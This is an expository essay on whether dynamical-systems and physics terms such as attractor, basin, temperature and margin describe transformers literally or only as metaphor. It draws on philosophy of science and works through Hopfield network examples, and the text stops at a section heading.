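# Attractors, basins and margins in interpretability research: physics terms as metaphor or mechanism

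## Transformers described as repeated maps

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside trained neural networks, especially transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Researchers in the field increasingly describe their findings with terms from physics and dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change step by step under a rule. They write that activations fall into an attractor, that prompts lie in a basin, and that networks go through a phase transition during training. In their original fields, these terms are defined precisely enough that applying them to a given system can be wrong. Whether they apply to a transformer depends on what we count as its state and what rule we use to describe how that state changes.

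### How a transformer produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

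Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and add to it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, never the ones after, and the weights depend on how well the vectors match. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ,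 its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the sampling temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 5 and 3. At T = 1 the first token gets a probability of 0.88. At T = 0.5 it gets 0.98, and at T = 2 it gets 0.73. As T approaches zero the top token always wins, which is called greedy decoding, and at very high T all tokens become almost equally likely. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next one.

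Softmax has the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, which describes a system exchanging heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature T. The probability of finding the system in a particular state falls exponentially with that state's energy E, in proportion to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. The two formulas match if we set a token's energy to minus its logit and k to 1, as Mattei and Loureiro explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

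Sources disagree about how much follows from this. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls T "a temperature in the physical sense". *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) accepts only a formal resemblance, because nothing in the computation represents the heat of the hardware, the power it draws or the correctness of the chosen token. The more cautious reading seems the right starting point. One can write any list of positive probabilities as a Boltzmann distribution by defining each energy as minus the logarithm of the probability, so the match in form is no evidence about the model. Some results do carry over about how the probabilities respond when T changes and the logits stay fixed. For example, Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher T means a higher entropy (a more even spread) for a single choice among fixed options. They also dispute the common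 belief that a higher T makes whole generated texts more diverse, so the result for a single choice may not extend to a sequence of choices.

### Reading activations and changing them

Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that collects the views of many researchers, describes the aim more broadly as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to narrower tasks on current models, where they can test whether a method works.

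Activation patching is the most common of the methods that change a model's internal state rather than only read it. An activation is a vector the model computes during a run, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer. As Heimersheim and Nanda describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the researcher overwrites an activation in one run with the corresponding activation saved from a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output.

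Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *PatchLens*. A model completes a sentence about the city of the Colosseum with "Rome". The researchers also run the model on a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower and take the residual stream at the token "Tower" after layer 20. When they convert that vector directly into vocabulary scores, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. When they paste the vector into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the model answers "Paris". The vocabulary scores show that the activation contains information about Paris, and the patched run shows that the activation is enough to change the answer, at least in that sentence.

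Patching one activation at a time generally tests only a small share of the disturbances a model could meet, which limits what it can show about stability. Suppose that patching one attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) shifts the gap between two logits by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that this experiment generally does not show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head also changed. Finding out requires intervening on both heads. When they did this for a well-studied pair in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The single measurement did carry over for that pair, though they call the result exploratory.

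### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of a state, the numbers that describe the system at one moment, and an update rule, the function that turns those numbers into the next state. The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state and this rule:

x → tanh(2x)

The S-shaped function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.1, five applications of the rule x → tanh(2x) give 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936. Further steps bring the state closer to about 0.957, which the rule leaves unchanged because tanh(2 × 0.957) is again about 0.957.

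A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. This rule has three: 0, a point near +0.957 and its mirror image near −0.957. Near 0 the rule has a slope of 2, so it roughly doubles any small displacement, and a state at 0.001 moves to about 0.002 and keeps going. Near the outer points the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth of its size. Farid gives the general test for systems with many numbers in their state. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes at that point, is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

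An attractor is a set of states that nearby states approach under repeated updating and return to after small disturbances. The fixed points near +0.957 and −0.957 are attractors. Zero is a fixed point but not an attractor, because nearby states move away from it. An attractor can also be larger than a point, such as a cycle of states that the system visits repeatedly. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here the positive numbers form the basin of +0.957 and the negative numbers form the basin of −0.957, with 0 as the border between them.

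These definitions assume that the rule can run for as many steps as needed. After two steps from 0.1, the state is 0.375, which is nearer to the unstable point than to the attractor, so somebody who stopped there would have little reason to suspect an attractor at 0.957. The example also uses the same rule at every step, which makes it an autonomous system. Replacing the 2 with 0.5 removes the outer fixed points, and every starting state then shrinks towards 0. So whether a state such as 0.1 is in a particular basin depends on the rule.

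### Layer steps, training steps and generation steps

Farid distinguishes three candidates for the repeated rule in a transformer and calls them the clocks of a language model. In a review of about 200 papers, Farid grades each correspondence with dynamics as proved, measured or conjectured.

The first runs through the layers:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the residual stream of all the tokens after l layers, and fₗ is what the next layer's attention and MLP add to it. The state has to include all the tokens because attention makes one token's update depend on other tokens. The equation has the form of an Euler step, the simplest way to approximate continuous motion on a computer, which is why many researchers treat depth as a kind of time.

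The textbook definitions fit this map poorly. A fixed point would be a state to which the layer adds nothing, but each layer has its own weights, so the eleventh layer may well move a state that the tenth left unchanged. Transformers also have few layers, between 6 and about 100 by Farid's count, and Farid concludes that finite-time versions have to replace long-run notions such as the attractor. Mathematicians do define attractors for rules that change over time, but the usual definition, the pullback attractor, requires starting times arbitrarily far in the past, and a transformer always starts at its first layer. The definitions fit better for the less common designs that apply the same block many times.

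Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, use "basin" for a set of internal states that correspond to the same output, and they state that they do not mean a basin of attraction in the strict sense. For example, suppose the output is the sign of x and the rule is x → x, which changes nothing. All positive numbers share an output and so form a basin by this definition, but no number approaches any other, and there is no attractor. The definition has the advantage of being testable in a real model, though a positive result leaves open whether the model has an attractor.

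The second map is training. Its state is the full set of weights θ, millions or billions of numbers, and its rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Pₜ ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text Bₜ. The gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so each update moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate ηₜ sets the length of the step, and Pₜ rescales the coordinates, as in common training methods such as Adam. With a constant learning rate, no rescaling and the whole dataset in every batch, this is an autonomous system, and the test from the tanh example applies. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The bottom attracts nearby weights if ηλ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the weights overshoot further with each step.

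In practice, every training step uses a different random batch, and the learning rate follows a schedule. Weights with zero gradient on one batch will usually move on the next. If the schedule lowers the learning rate to zero, the weights stop wherever they are. Settled weights are therefore weak evidence that training reached an attractor of the loss.

The third map is generation:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ)/T), sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

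The state sₙ is the context, all the text so far. The model computes logits z from it, draws a token yₙ₊₁ from the resulting probabilities and appends it. Above zero temperature the next state is random, so a context has only some probability of reaching a given attractor, and basins no longer have sharp boundaries. Hydari and Iqbal note that a run becomes reproducible if the random number generator is fixed along with everything else. But this only repeats one sequence of random draws. There are also too many states to survey. By Hydari and Iqbal's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token continuations.

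The more basic difficulty is that the context grows with every step. Even a model that writes the same word forever never returns to an earlier state, because each context is one token longer than the last, so by the strict definition it has no fixed points or cycles. Farid accepts this and interprets claims about attractors in generation as claims about the most recent tokens, which can repeat. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the earlier tokens, which still affect generation. In the same paper's experiments on GPT-2, repetition loops became harder to leave as they went on.

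The three maps are nested. Every generated token requires a full pass through the layers, and training sets the weights that both of the other maps use. A loop in the text, a cluster of activations and a minimum of the loss may therefore all be called attractors, even though they are sets of different things under different rules. These differences don't matter for an analogy, but a literal claim that a transformer has an attractor, a basin or a phase transition has to specify a state and a rule and be backed by a measurement. For which of these terms has anyone made such a measurement in a transformer, and what conclusions does it support?

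## What separates a metaphor, a measurement and a mechanism

A researcher who calls some pattern in a transformer an attractor may mean that it resembles one, that it passes a test for being one, or that particular parts of the model make it one. An experiment can support the weakest of these claims and leave the others open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners in clarifying its concepts. Physicists, psychologists and neuroscientists have already done much of the work on this problem, because they have had similar trouble with borrowed words.

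### What an analogy leaves open

Nineteenth-century physicists worked out how gases behave by treating molecules as tiny billiard balls. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties in such a comparison into three groups. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as the fact that molecules and billiard balls both have mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of properties that we don't yet know to be similar or different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of whether molecules and balls have the same cross section, which is roughly the size of the target they present in a collision.

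As Frigg explains in the book chapter *Analogy*, research moves properties out of the neutral group and into one of the others. The theory of gases shows how. If molecules behave like hard balls, the viscosity of a gas (its resistance to flow) is roughly

η = ρvλ/3,

where ρ is the density, v is the average speed of the molecules and λ is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. Doubling the density halves λ, so the two changes cancel and the viscosity stays the same. James Clerk Maxwell, who derived this result, found it surprising and then confirmed it by experiment in the 1860s. The formula also implies that viscosity grows with the square root of the temperature, as v does, but Maxwell measured a steeper rise. He gave up the hard balls and assumed instead that molecules repel each other at a distance.

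We can sort the properties of a supposed attractor in a transformer's layers the same way. The positive analogy includes the layers having a state and a rule that updates it. The negative analogy includes each layer having its own weights and the updates stopping after at most about 100 steps. Whether a state returns after being pushed off course is part of the neutral analogy until someone measures it.

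By Hesse's guideline, quoted in Norton's *Analogy* (2011), an inference from known similarities to a further one is strong if we have reason to think that the shared properties cause the new one, and weak if the known differences tend to prevent it. In the standard examples of attractors, states converge because the same rule acts on them repeatedly, which doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer's layers. Knowing that nearby activations give the same output is therefore weak evidence that a disturbed activation would return. Morgan's *The Technology of Analogical Models* uses the economist Irving Fisher's models to argue that Hesse's account should take more notice of negative properties, meaning the known differences. That criticism seems right for transformers, because they lack the repeated rule that the inference relies on.

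Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows from high density to low, which suggested to physicists that heat is a conserved substance. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other, so the inference was wrong even though the similarity was real. Norton holds that an analogical inference is only as good as the facts that support it. For physics terms applied to transformers, those have to be facts about transformers.

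Hesse also distinguished formal analogies from material ones. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit are formally analogous because the same equation describes both, though they are made of different things. The match between softmax and the Boltzmann distribution is also a formal analogy, so it supports only conclusions that follow from the equation.

### Metaphors that come before the theory

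These standards may seem too strict for a young field, where researchers often need a word before they know exactly what it refers to. Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, argued that some metaphors, called theory-constitutive, help scientists develop their theories and fit their language to the causal structure of the world. Boyd's main example was cognitive psychology, where researchers described thought in terms borrowed from computers, such as information processing and memory stores, before they had a literal way to state their theory. A teacher who compares the atom to a solar system can drop the comparison once the student understands the physics, but researchers can't yet drop a constitutive metaphor because they have no literal statement to replace it. They make it precise by finding out what the two things being compared have in common.

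By Boyd's argument, "attractor" could be a reasonable word for interpretability researchers to use while its meaning is still vague. Pylyshyn (1993), in *Metaphorical imprecision and the "top-down" research strategy*, replied that where views differ, "aiming at" is no substitute for detailed argument. Hoping that "basin" refers to some real structure in a model doesn't show that the structure is there. Pylyshyn did find imprecision useful when it concerned what a term refers to and not the logic of the claim. By that standard, researchers could leave open exactly which activations "basin" covers, but they would still have to decide whether being in a basin implies returning to something after a push.

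A metaphor can also guide a field in the wrong direction for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they looked for harmonic patterns in the frequencies of light that atoms emit. Quantum theory later explained those frequencies entirely differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, which recounts this case, adds that an unproductive analogy can become entrenched when researchers construct data that conform to it. Boyd gives a good reason to start with a vague word, but results described with that word aren't evidence that it applies.

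### Defining a word by its measurement

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept is synonymous with the operations we use to measure it. The length of a table, for example, is what we find by laying a ruler along it. On this view, which became known as operationalism, a researcher who uses the word "basin" has to say what procedure would show that an activation is in one.

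The standard difficulty is that each procedure then defines a different concept. Astronomers can't lay rulers between stars, so they calculate distances from angles and light. Bridgman accepted that length measured by ruler and length measured by light are strictly two concepts, even if the measurements agree wherever we can compare them. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly and science would lose its general laws. Even mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure two different things.

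In interpretability, whether an activation has left a stable region can depend on the test used. Take again a vocabulary of two tokens with logits 5 and 3, and suppose that a researcher shifts an activation so that the logits become 4 and 3. The top token stays the same, but its probability at temperature 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The activation is still in the same stable region if the test checks only the top token, but it has left if the test allows a probability change of at most 0.05. Someone who tests whether disturbed states move back together could find no basin at all, as with the rule x → x.

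Psychologists faced the same problem with qualities such as anxiety, which no single test defines. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no further interpretation. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others may reasonably ask for more evidence and propose other readings. That claim places the test in a network of expected relations, for instance with other tests of anxiety and with behaviour under stress. Results from several procedures support the claim if they fit this network. If they don't, either the test is poor, the theory is wrong or the experiment failed, and it may take more work to find out which.

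Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that a test should also correlate only weakly with tests of other things. If an anxiety test correlates as strongly with a test of reading speed as with other anxiety tests, it may only show who works through questionnaires quickly. Similarly, a procedure for finding basins in a transformer should be able to give a negative result. If it finds equally large and stable basins in a network with random weights, it is probably detecting a property of the architecture or of the researchers' distance measure, rather than anything the model has learned.

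One careful experiment can establish that an activation can move by a distance d before the top token changes, just as it can establish a correlation. The claim that the activation lies in a basin of attraction also describes what later updates do to disturbed states, so it needs evidence from at least one other procedure.

### Parts, and equations without parts

Several procedures may detect the same thing without showing what produces it. For that, we need to describe a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), an influential paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting condition to some end condition. A nerve cell fires, for example, because channels in its membrane open when the voltage rises and let in positively charged sodium ions, which raise the voltage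 further. A description of the mechanism has to include what the parts are, what each one does and how they fit together.

David Kaplan and Craver applied this idea to mathematical models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Otherwise the model only redescribes the phenomenon. One of their examples, a model of finger movements, uses "attractor" in its strict sense.

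Suppose that someone moves both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up. At some speed most people switch, without meaning to, to a mirror pattern in which both fingers move inwards and then outwards. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with the equation

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The variable φ is the relative phase of the fingers, which is 0° for the mirror pattern and 180° for the parallel one. Both a and b are positive, and b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Near 180°, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 4b − a, so the parallel pattern is an attractor only when b/a is above 1/4. The mirror pattern is an attractor at every speed.

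The equation also implies that the parallel pattern recovers from a disturbance more slowly when the fingers are close to switching, which wasn't part of the original observation. If a is 1, a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 1 when b is 0.5 but only 0.2 when b is 0.3, so recovery takes five times as long. Later experiments by Kelso and colleagues found this slower recovery, along with larger fluctuations in the phase before the switch.

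Kaplan and Craver didn't think this success made the model an explanation, since a barometer also predicts storms without explaining them. The phase φ describes a relation between two fingers, and nobody had shown which parts of the nervous system a and b stand for.

Other philosophers think that an equation can explain by itself. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder discussed the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. Van Gelder argued that an equation for the angle of the arms explains this better than any account in terms of symbols and computation, and that the mind may be similar. This works better as an argument against computation than against mechanisms.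 His equation meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement rather well, since its terms include the length of the arms, the friction in the hinges and the speed of the engine.

In *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008), Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein made the stronger claim that a dynamical explanation doesn't have to propose a mechanism. In their view, it shows that a set of equations captures how certain quantities change over time. If the equations also correctly predict what would happen in other conditions, science doesn't always need to identify the parts as well. The barometer is a poor comparison on this view, because changing the speed of the fingers changes which patterns are stable, while pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather.

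This is partly a dispute about the word "explain", but the two kinds of model also let us predict the effects of different changes. The finger equation predicts what happens when the fingers move faster or are nudged, but not what happens when a particular part of the brain is injured. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what will happen if they remove an attention head or train a network further. They generally can't predict that from an equation fitted only to the network's behaviour, so for their purposes the demand for parts seems justified, even if the equation explains something without them.

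### The meanings of "mechanistic"

Research called "mechanistic" does not necessarily meet this demand, because the word has several meanings. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses among interpretability researchers. The narrow technical sense covers work that finds causal mechanisms inside the model that turn inputs into outputs, and the broader technical sense covers any work that describes a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. "Mechanistic" may refer to work by the community that grew up around the term, which drew many people worried about AI risk, or to interpretability research in general.

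Their example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given the text ABABA, these attention heads find an earlier A and, together with other heads, attend to the token after it, so the model predicts B. This is close to Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of a mechanism, which has parts, activities and an organisation. Some researchers want an even narrower definition, which requires explaining the whole causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting B.

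Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that few researchers now keep to a strict causal definition. They mention a guide by Nanda that counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the paper it credited with the technique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to restore a technical meaning. They define the field as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic (about things really present in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. This definition describes what the field could aim for better than it describes how people use the word "mechanistic". A paper on mechanistic interpretability may call a cluster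 of activations an attractor without making any causal claim.

### Renaming the term

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described a related problem in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers would call a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assume it had something to do with understanding. McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. He suggested renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding. He also complained that the name of the General Problem Solver, a well-known early program, had caused needless excitement, and said the program should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

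The same test works for borrowed physics terms. If we rename Nishikawa and colleagues' basin a "same-output set", everything that follows from their definition still holds. But the claim that the model is trapped in the set, or that getting out would take effort, now looks unsupported, because it depended on our picture of a ball in a bowl. In the finger experiment, we could call the two attractors pattern 1 and pattern 2 and still predict slower recovery, because that prediction follows from the equation.

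A claim that fails the test may still be true, but its evidence has to come from somewhere other than the name. The test also doesn't show that researchers should always use neutral names. Unlike "same-output set", "basin" suggests pushing an activation to see whether it returns, which is the kind of benefit Boyd had in mind.

### Four uses of a borrowed term

We can combine these demands into a four-step scale, though none of the writers above proposed it in this form. The scale grades how a particular claim uses a word, so the same word can be a metaphor in one paper and a mechanistic term in another. The last column gives hypothetical examples for the word "attractor".

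| Use of the term | Requirement | What would meet it in a transformer's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | One known similarity and one open question that the comparison raises | Activations for the same answer lie close together, and nobody knows whether they return after a push |
| Operational | A measuring procedure, a threshold and a comparison case | Push an activation at layer 10, require at least half of the displacement to disappear by layer 20, and repeat the test on an untrained model |
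| Predictive | A further prediction from the parent theory, which a new experiment then confirms | Predict that recovery slows as changes to the prompt bring the model closer to switching answers, and then observe the slowing |
| Mechanistic | Identified parts, such that changing them changes the effect as predicted | Name the heads or MLPs that remove the displacement, predict how much recovery the model loses without them, and switch them off |

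The numbers in the operational row are arbitrary, like most thresholds. A researcher should set them before looking at the results, and preferably show that the finding still holds under moderate changes to them.

Prediction may be the hardest step for this field. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that deep learning has few theories that predict reliably far from the conditions they were developed in, whereas the gravity we measure on the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit. Most successful results in AI come from trying things to see what works, and rarely from confirming a prediction. But a physics term comes with a theory that already makes predictions, and a researcher can test one of them in a transformer.

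A study can also find causes inside a model without showing that a borrowed physics term is more than a metaphor. The patching experiment with the Eiffel Tower showed that an activation can cause the answer "Paris". If Lincroft and colleagues had added that the activation lies in the attractor for Paris, their experiment would not have supported that claim, because they didn't measure whether activations return to any state after being disturbed.

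People who agree with Chemero and Silberstein may consider a predictive term fully explanatory and see no need for the mechanistic step. The scale doesn't settle that question and records only what researchers have shown. Some neural networks can reach the mechanistic step, since the physicist John Hopfield designed one in 1982 whose attractors follow from its update rule.

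## Hopfield networks, where the terms are exact

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that recalls a whole memory from a part of it. Given "& Wannier, (1941)", such a memory should return the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, ideally even if the name is misspelled "Vannier". The network recalls a memory by settling into an attractor. Its attractors, basins, energy and margins all have exact definitions, and in a small network we can work them out by hand.

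### Memories as energy minima

The mathematics came from models of magnets. In the Ising model, a piece of iron consists of many small magnets called spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). The energy of an arrangement is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ SᵢSⱼ,

where Sᵢ is the direction of spin i, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between spins i and j, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A positive coupling lowers the energy when two spins agree, and a negative one lowers it when they disagree. In iron the couplings are positive, so the energy is lowest when all the spins align. A spin glass is a disordered magnet with couplings of both signs. Usually no arrangement satisfies every pair, and the energy has many local minima.

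Hopfield used such minima as memories. Physicists normally start from the interactions and look for the minima. As the physicist Haim Sompolinsky explained in AIP's magazine *Physics Today*, Hopfield started from the minima he wanted and asked which interactions would produce them. His answer was to strengthen the connection between two units for every memory in which they agree and weaken it for every memory in which they disagree. If ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a memory and N is the number of units, the weights are

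Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the memories and no unit connects to itself. Hopfield mostly used units with the values 0 and 1, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic simpler.

To update the network, we pick a unit at random and add up its input from the others, hᵢ = Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ. The unit becomes +1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative. Then we pick another unit, and so on.

The energy can never rise under this rule if the weights are symmetric, meaning that Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ. When unit i changes, only the terms of the energy that contain Sᵢ change with it. With symmetric weights these terms add up to −Sᵢhᵢ, so a change of ΔSᵢ in the unit changes the energy by

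ΔE = −ΔSᵢ hᵢ.

A unit changes only towards the sign of its input, so ΔSᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. The network has finitely many states, so the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network must end in a state that no update changes. With asymmetric weights, half of the energy change depends on the unit's outgoing connections, which don't affect its update, so the energy may rise.

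Hopfield's energy rules out some network behavior. For example, a symmetric network that updates one unit at a time can't cycle between states. The formal match between softmax and the Boltzmann distribution doesn't rule out any behavior.

### Six units and one pattern

Suppose a network has six units and stores one pattern. Every weight is then ξᵢξⱼ/6. When the network is in the pattern, each unit receives five inputs of size 1/6 that all push it toward its current value, so its margin is 5/6. There are 30 ordered pairs of units, so the energy is −½ × 30 × 1/6 = −2.5. The table shows the effect of flipping some units. Inputs in the table are positive if they push a unit toward its value in the pattern.

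| Wrong units | Energy | Input to a wrong unit | Input to a correct unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | none wrong | 5/6 | Stays |
| 1 | −0.83 | 5/6 | 3/6 | Returns to the pattern |
| 2 | +0.17 | 3/6 | 1/6 | Returns to the pattern |
| 3 | +0.5 | 1/6 | −1/6 | Depends on the order of updates |

With one or two wrong units, every unit's input favours the pattern, so the wrong units flip back and the correct ones stay, whatever order they update in. With three wrong units, the outcome depends on which unit updates first. If it is a wrong unit, it flips back and the network returns to the pattern. If it is a correct unit, it becomes wrong too, and the network ends in the pattern's mirror image, in which every unit has the opposite value. The mirror image is also an attractor with an energy of −2.5, although nobody stored it.

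Of the 64 possible states, 22 always lead to the pattern, 22 always lead to its mirror image, and the 20 states with three wrong units form the border. If all the units updated at once, a border state would alternate with its opposite forever. So the same weights can give different basins under different update rules.

We can also predict what happens when we remove connections. Suppose we cut the connections between unit 1 and units 2 and 3. Unit 1 now has three inputs, so its margin falls to 3/6, and two wrong inputs are enough to flip it. If units 4 and 5 start out wrong and unit 1 updates first, it flips to the wrong value. If units 6, 2 and 3 then update in that order, they flip too, and the network ends in the mirror image of the pattern. Before the cut, the network would have returned to the pattern from the same starting state. "Attractor" is a mechanistic term here because we know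 which connections hold the state in place, and removing some of them changes the basin as predicted.

In larger networks with several memories, an attractor isn't necessarily something the network was built to remember. Hopfield simulated a network of 30 units with five memories, starting it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a memory or its mirror image, 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest ended very near a memory. When the starting state differed from the nearest memory in at most five units, the network reached that memory more than 90% of the time, but with twelve differing units this fell to about 20%. A network of N units could hold about 0.15N memories before recall became poor.

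Hopfield also tried random asymmetric weights, for which the energy argument fails. The network usually still settled into one of a few stable states, though it sometimes cycled between two states or wandered within a small region. "Memory and Attractor Dynamics", a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, likewise explains that asymmetric networks can have attractors even though the energy picture does not carry over to them. Attractors in a system are therefore not evidence that it has an energy function.

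### From margins to basins

A margin of 5/6 means little on its own, because multiplying all the weights by ten would raise it to 8.3 without changing what any unit does. The stability parameter studied by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner avoids this problem by dividing the margin by the length of the unit's weight vector:

κ = ξᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼξⱼ / √(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²).

In the six-unit network κ is √5, or about 2.24, and stays there however we rescale the weights.

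Gardner asked how good the best possible network could be, whatever rule set its weights. Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that Gardner considered all possible sets of weights and calculated what share of them would store a given number of random patterns. Her result implies a trade-off between the number of patterns and their margin. In a large network with half as many patterns as units, the largest κ that every pattern can have is about 1.03. It falls to about 0.47 with as many patterns as units, and to zero with twice as many.

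A margin also gives a minimum size for the basin, which Krauth and Mézard (1987) derived in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*. If no weight is larger than w, one wrong unit can reduce another unit's input by at most 2w. A unit with margin m therefore keeps the right sign as long as fewer than m/2w of its inputs are wrong. For our six units this is (5/6)/(2/6) = 2.5, so two wrong units are safe, which matches what we found. The guarantee is much weaker in larger networks. With 80 units and 40 patterns, their best weights guaranteed recovery in a single step from about three wrong units. The basin could be larger, since a state that is still partly wrong after one step may improve in the next.

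Krauth, Nadal and Mézard (1988), in *The roles of stability and symmetry in the dynamics of neural networks*, studied the whole basin. They built random networks around a single pattern and controlled κ and the symmetry of the weights, which runs from 1 for fully symmetric weights through 0 to −1 for fully antisymmetric ones. They measured how close a state was to the pattern by its overlap q, which is 1 if every unit is correct and 0 if half are. For large networks with zero symmetry, each step changes the overlap by the rule

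q → erf(κq / √(2(1 − q²))),

where erf is an S-shaped function similar to tanh. This reduces a network with any number of units to a one-number system like our tanh example. The pattern, at q = 1, is an attractor, and the border of its basin is an unstable fixed point called the critical overlap.

A modest increase in the margin κ can make the basin much larger. When κ is 1, the critical overlap is about 0.76, so the network recovers if fewer than 12% of its units are wrong. When κ is 1.2, the critical overlap drops to about 0.41, and the network can recover with nearly 30% of its units wrong. Above a κ of about 1.25, any positive overlap is enough for recovery.

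Symmetry had the opposite effect. At a κ of 1.2 and a symmetry of 0.75, the critical overlap was about 0.7, or only 15% of units wrong. So the symmetry that guarantees an energy function tends to shrink the basins. Krauth and colleagues expected the same in networks with many stored patterns, but there the learning rule sets both the margin and the symmetry, so one can't vary them freely. When they compared their simplified networks with ones that had learned many patterns, the basins agreed closely for one learning rule and only roughly for another.

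In a Hopfield network, "margin" and "basin" are different measurements, and the known relation between them depends on repeated updates. A classifier that makes one decision and stops has margins but no basins of attraction.

### A template from magnetism

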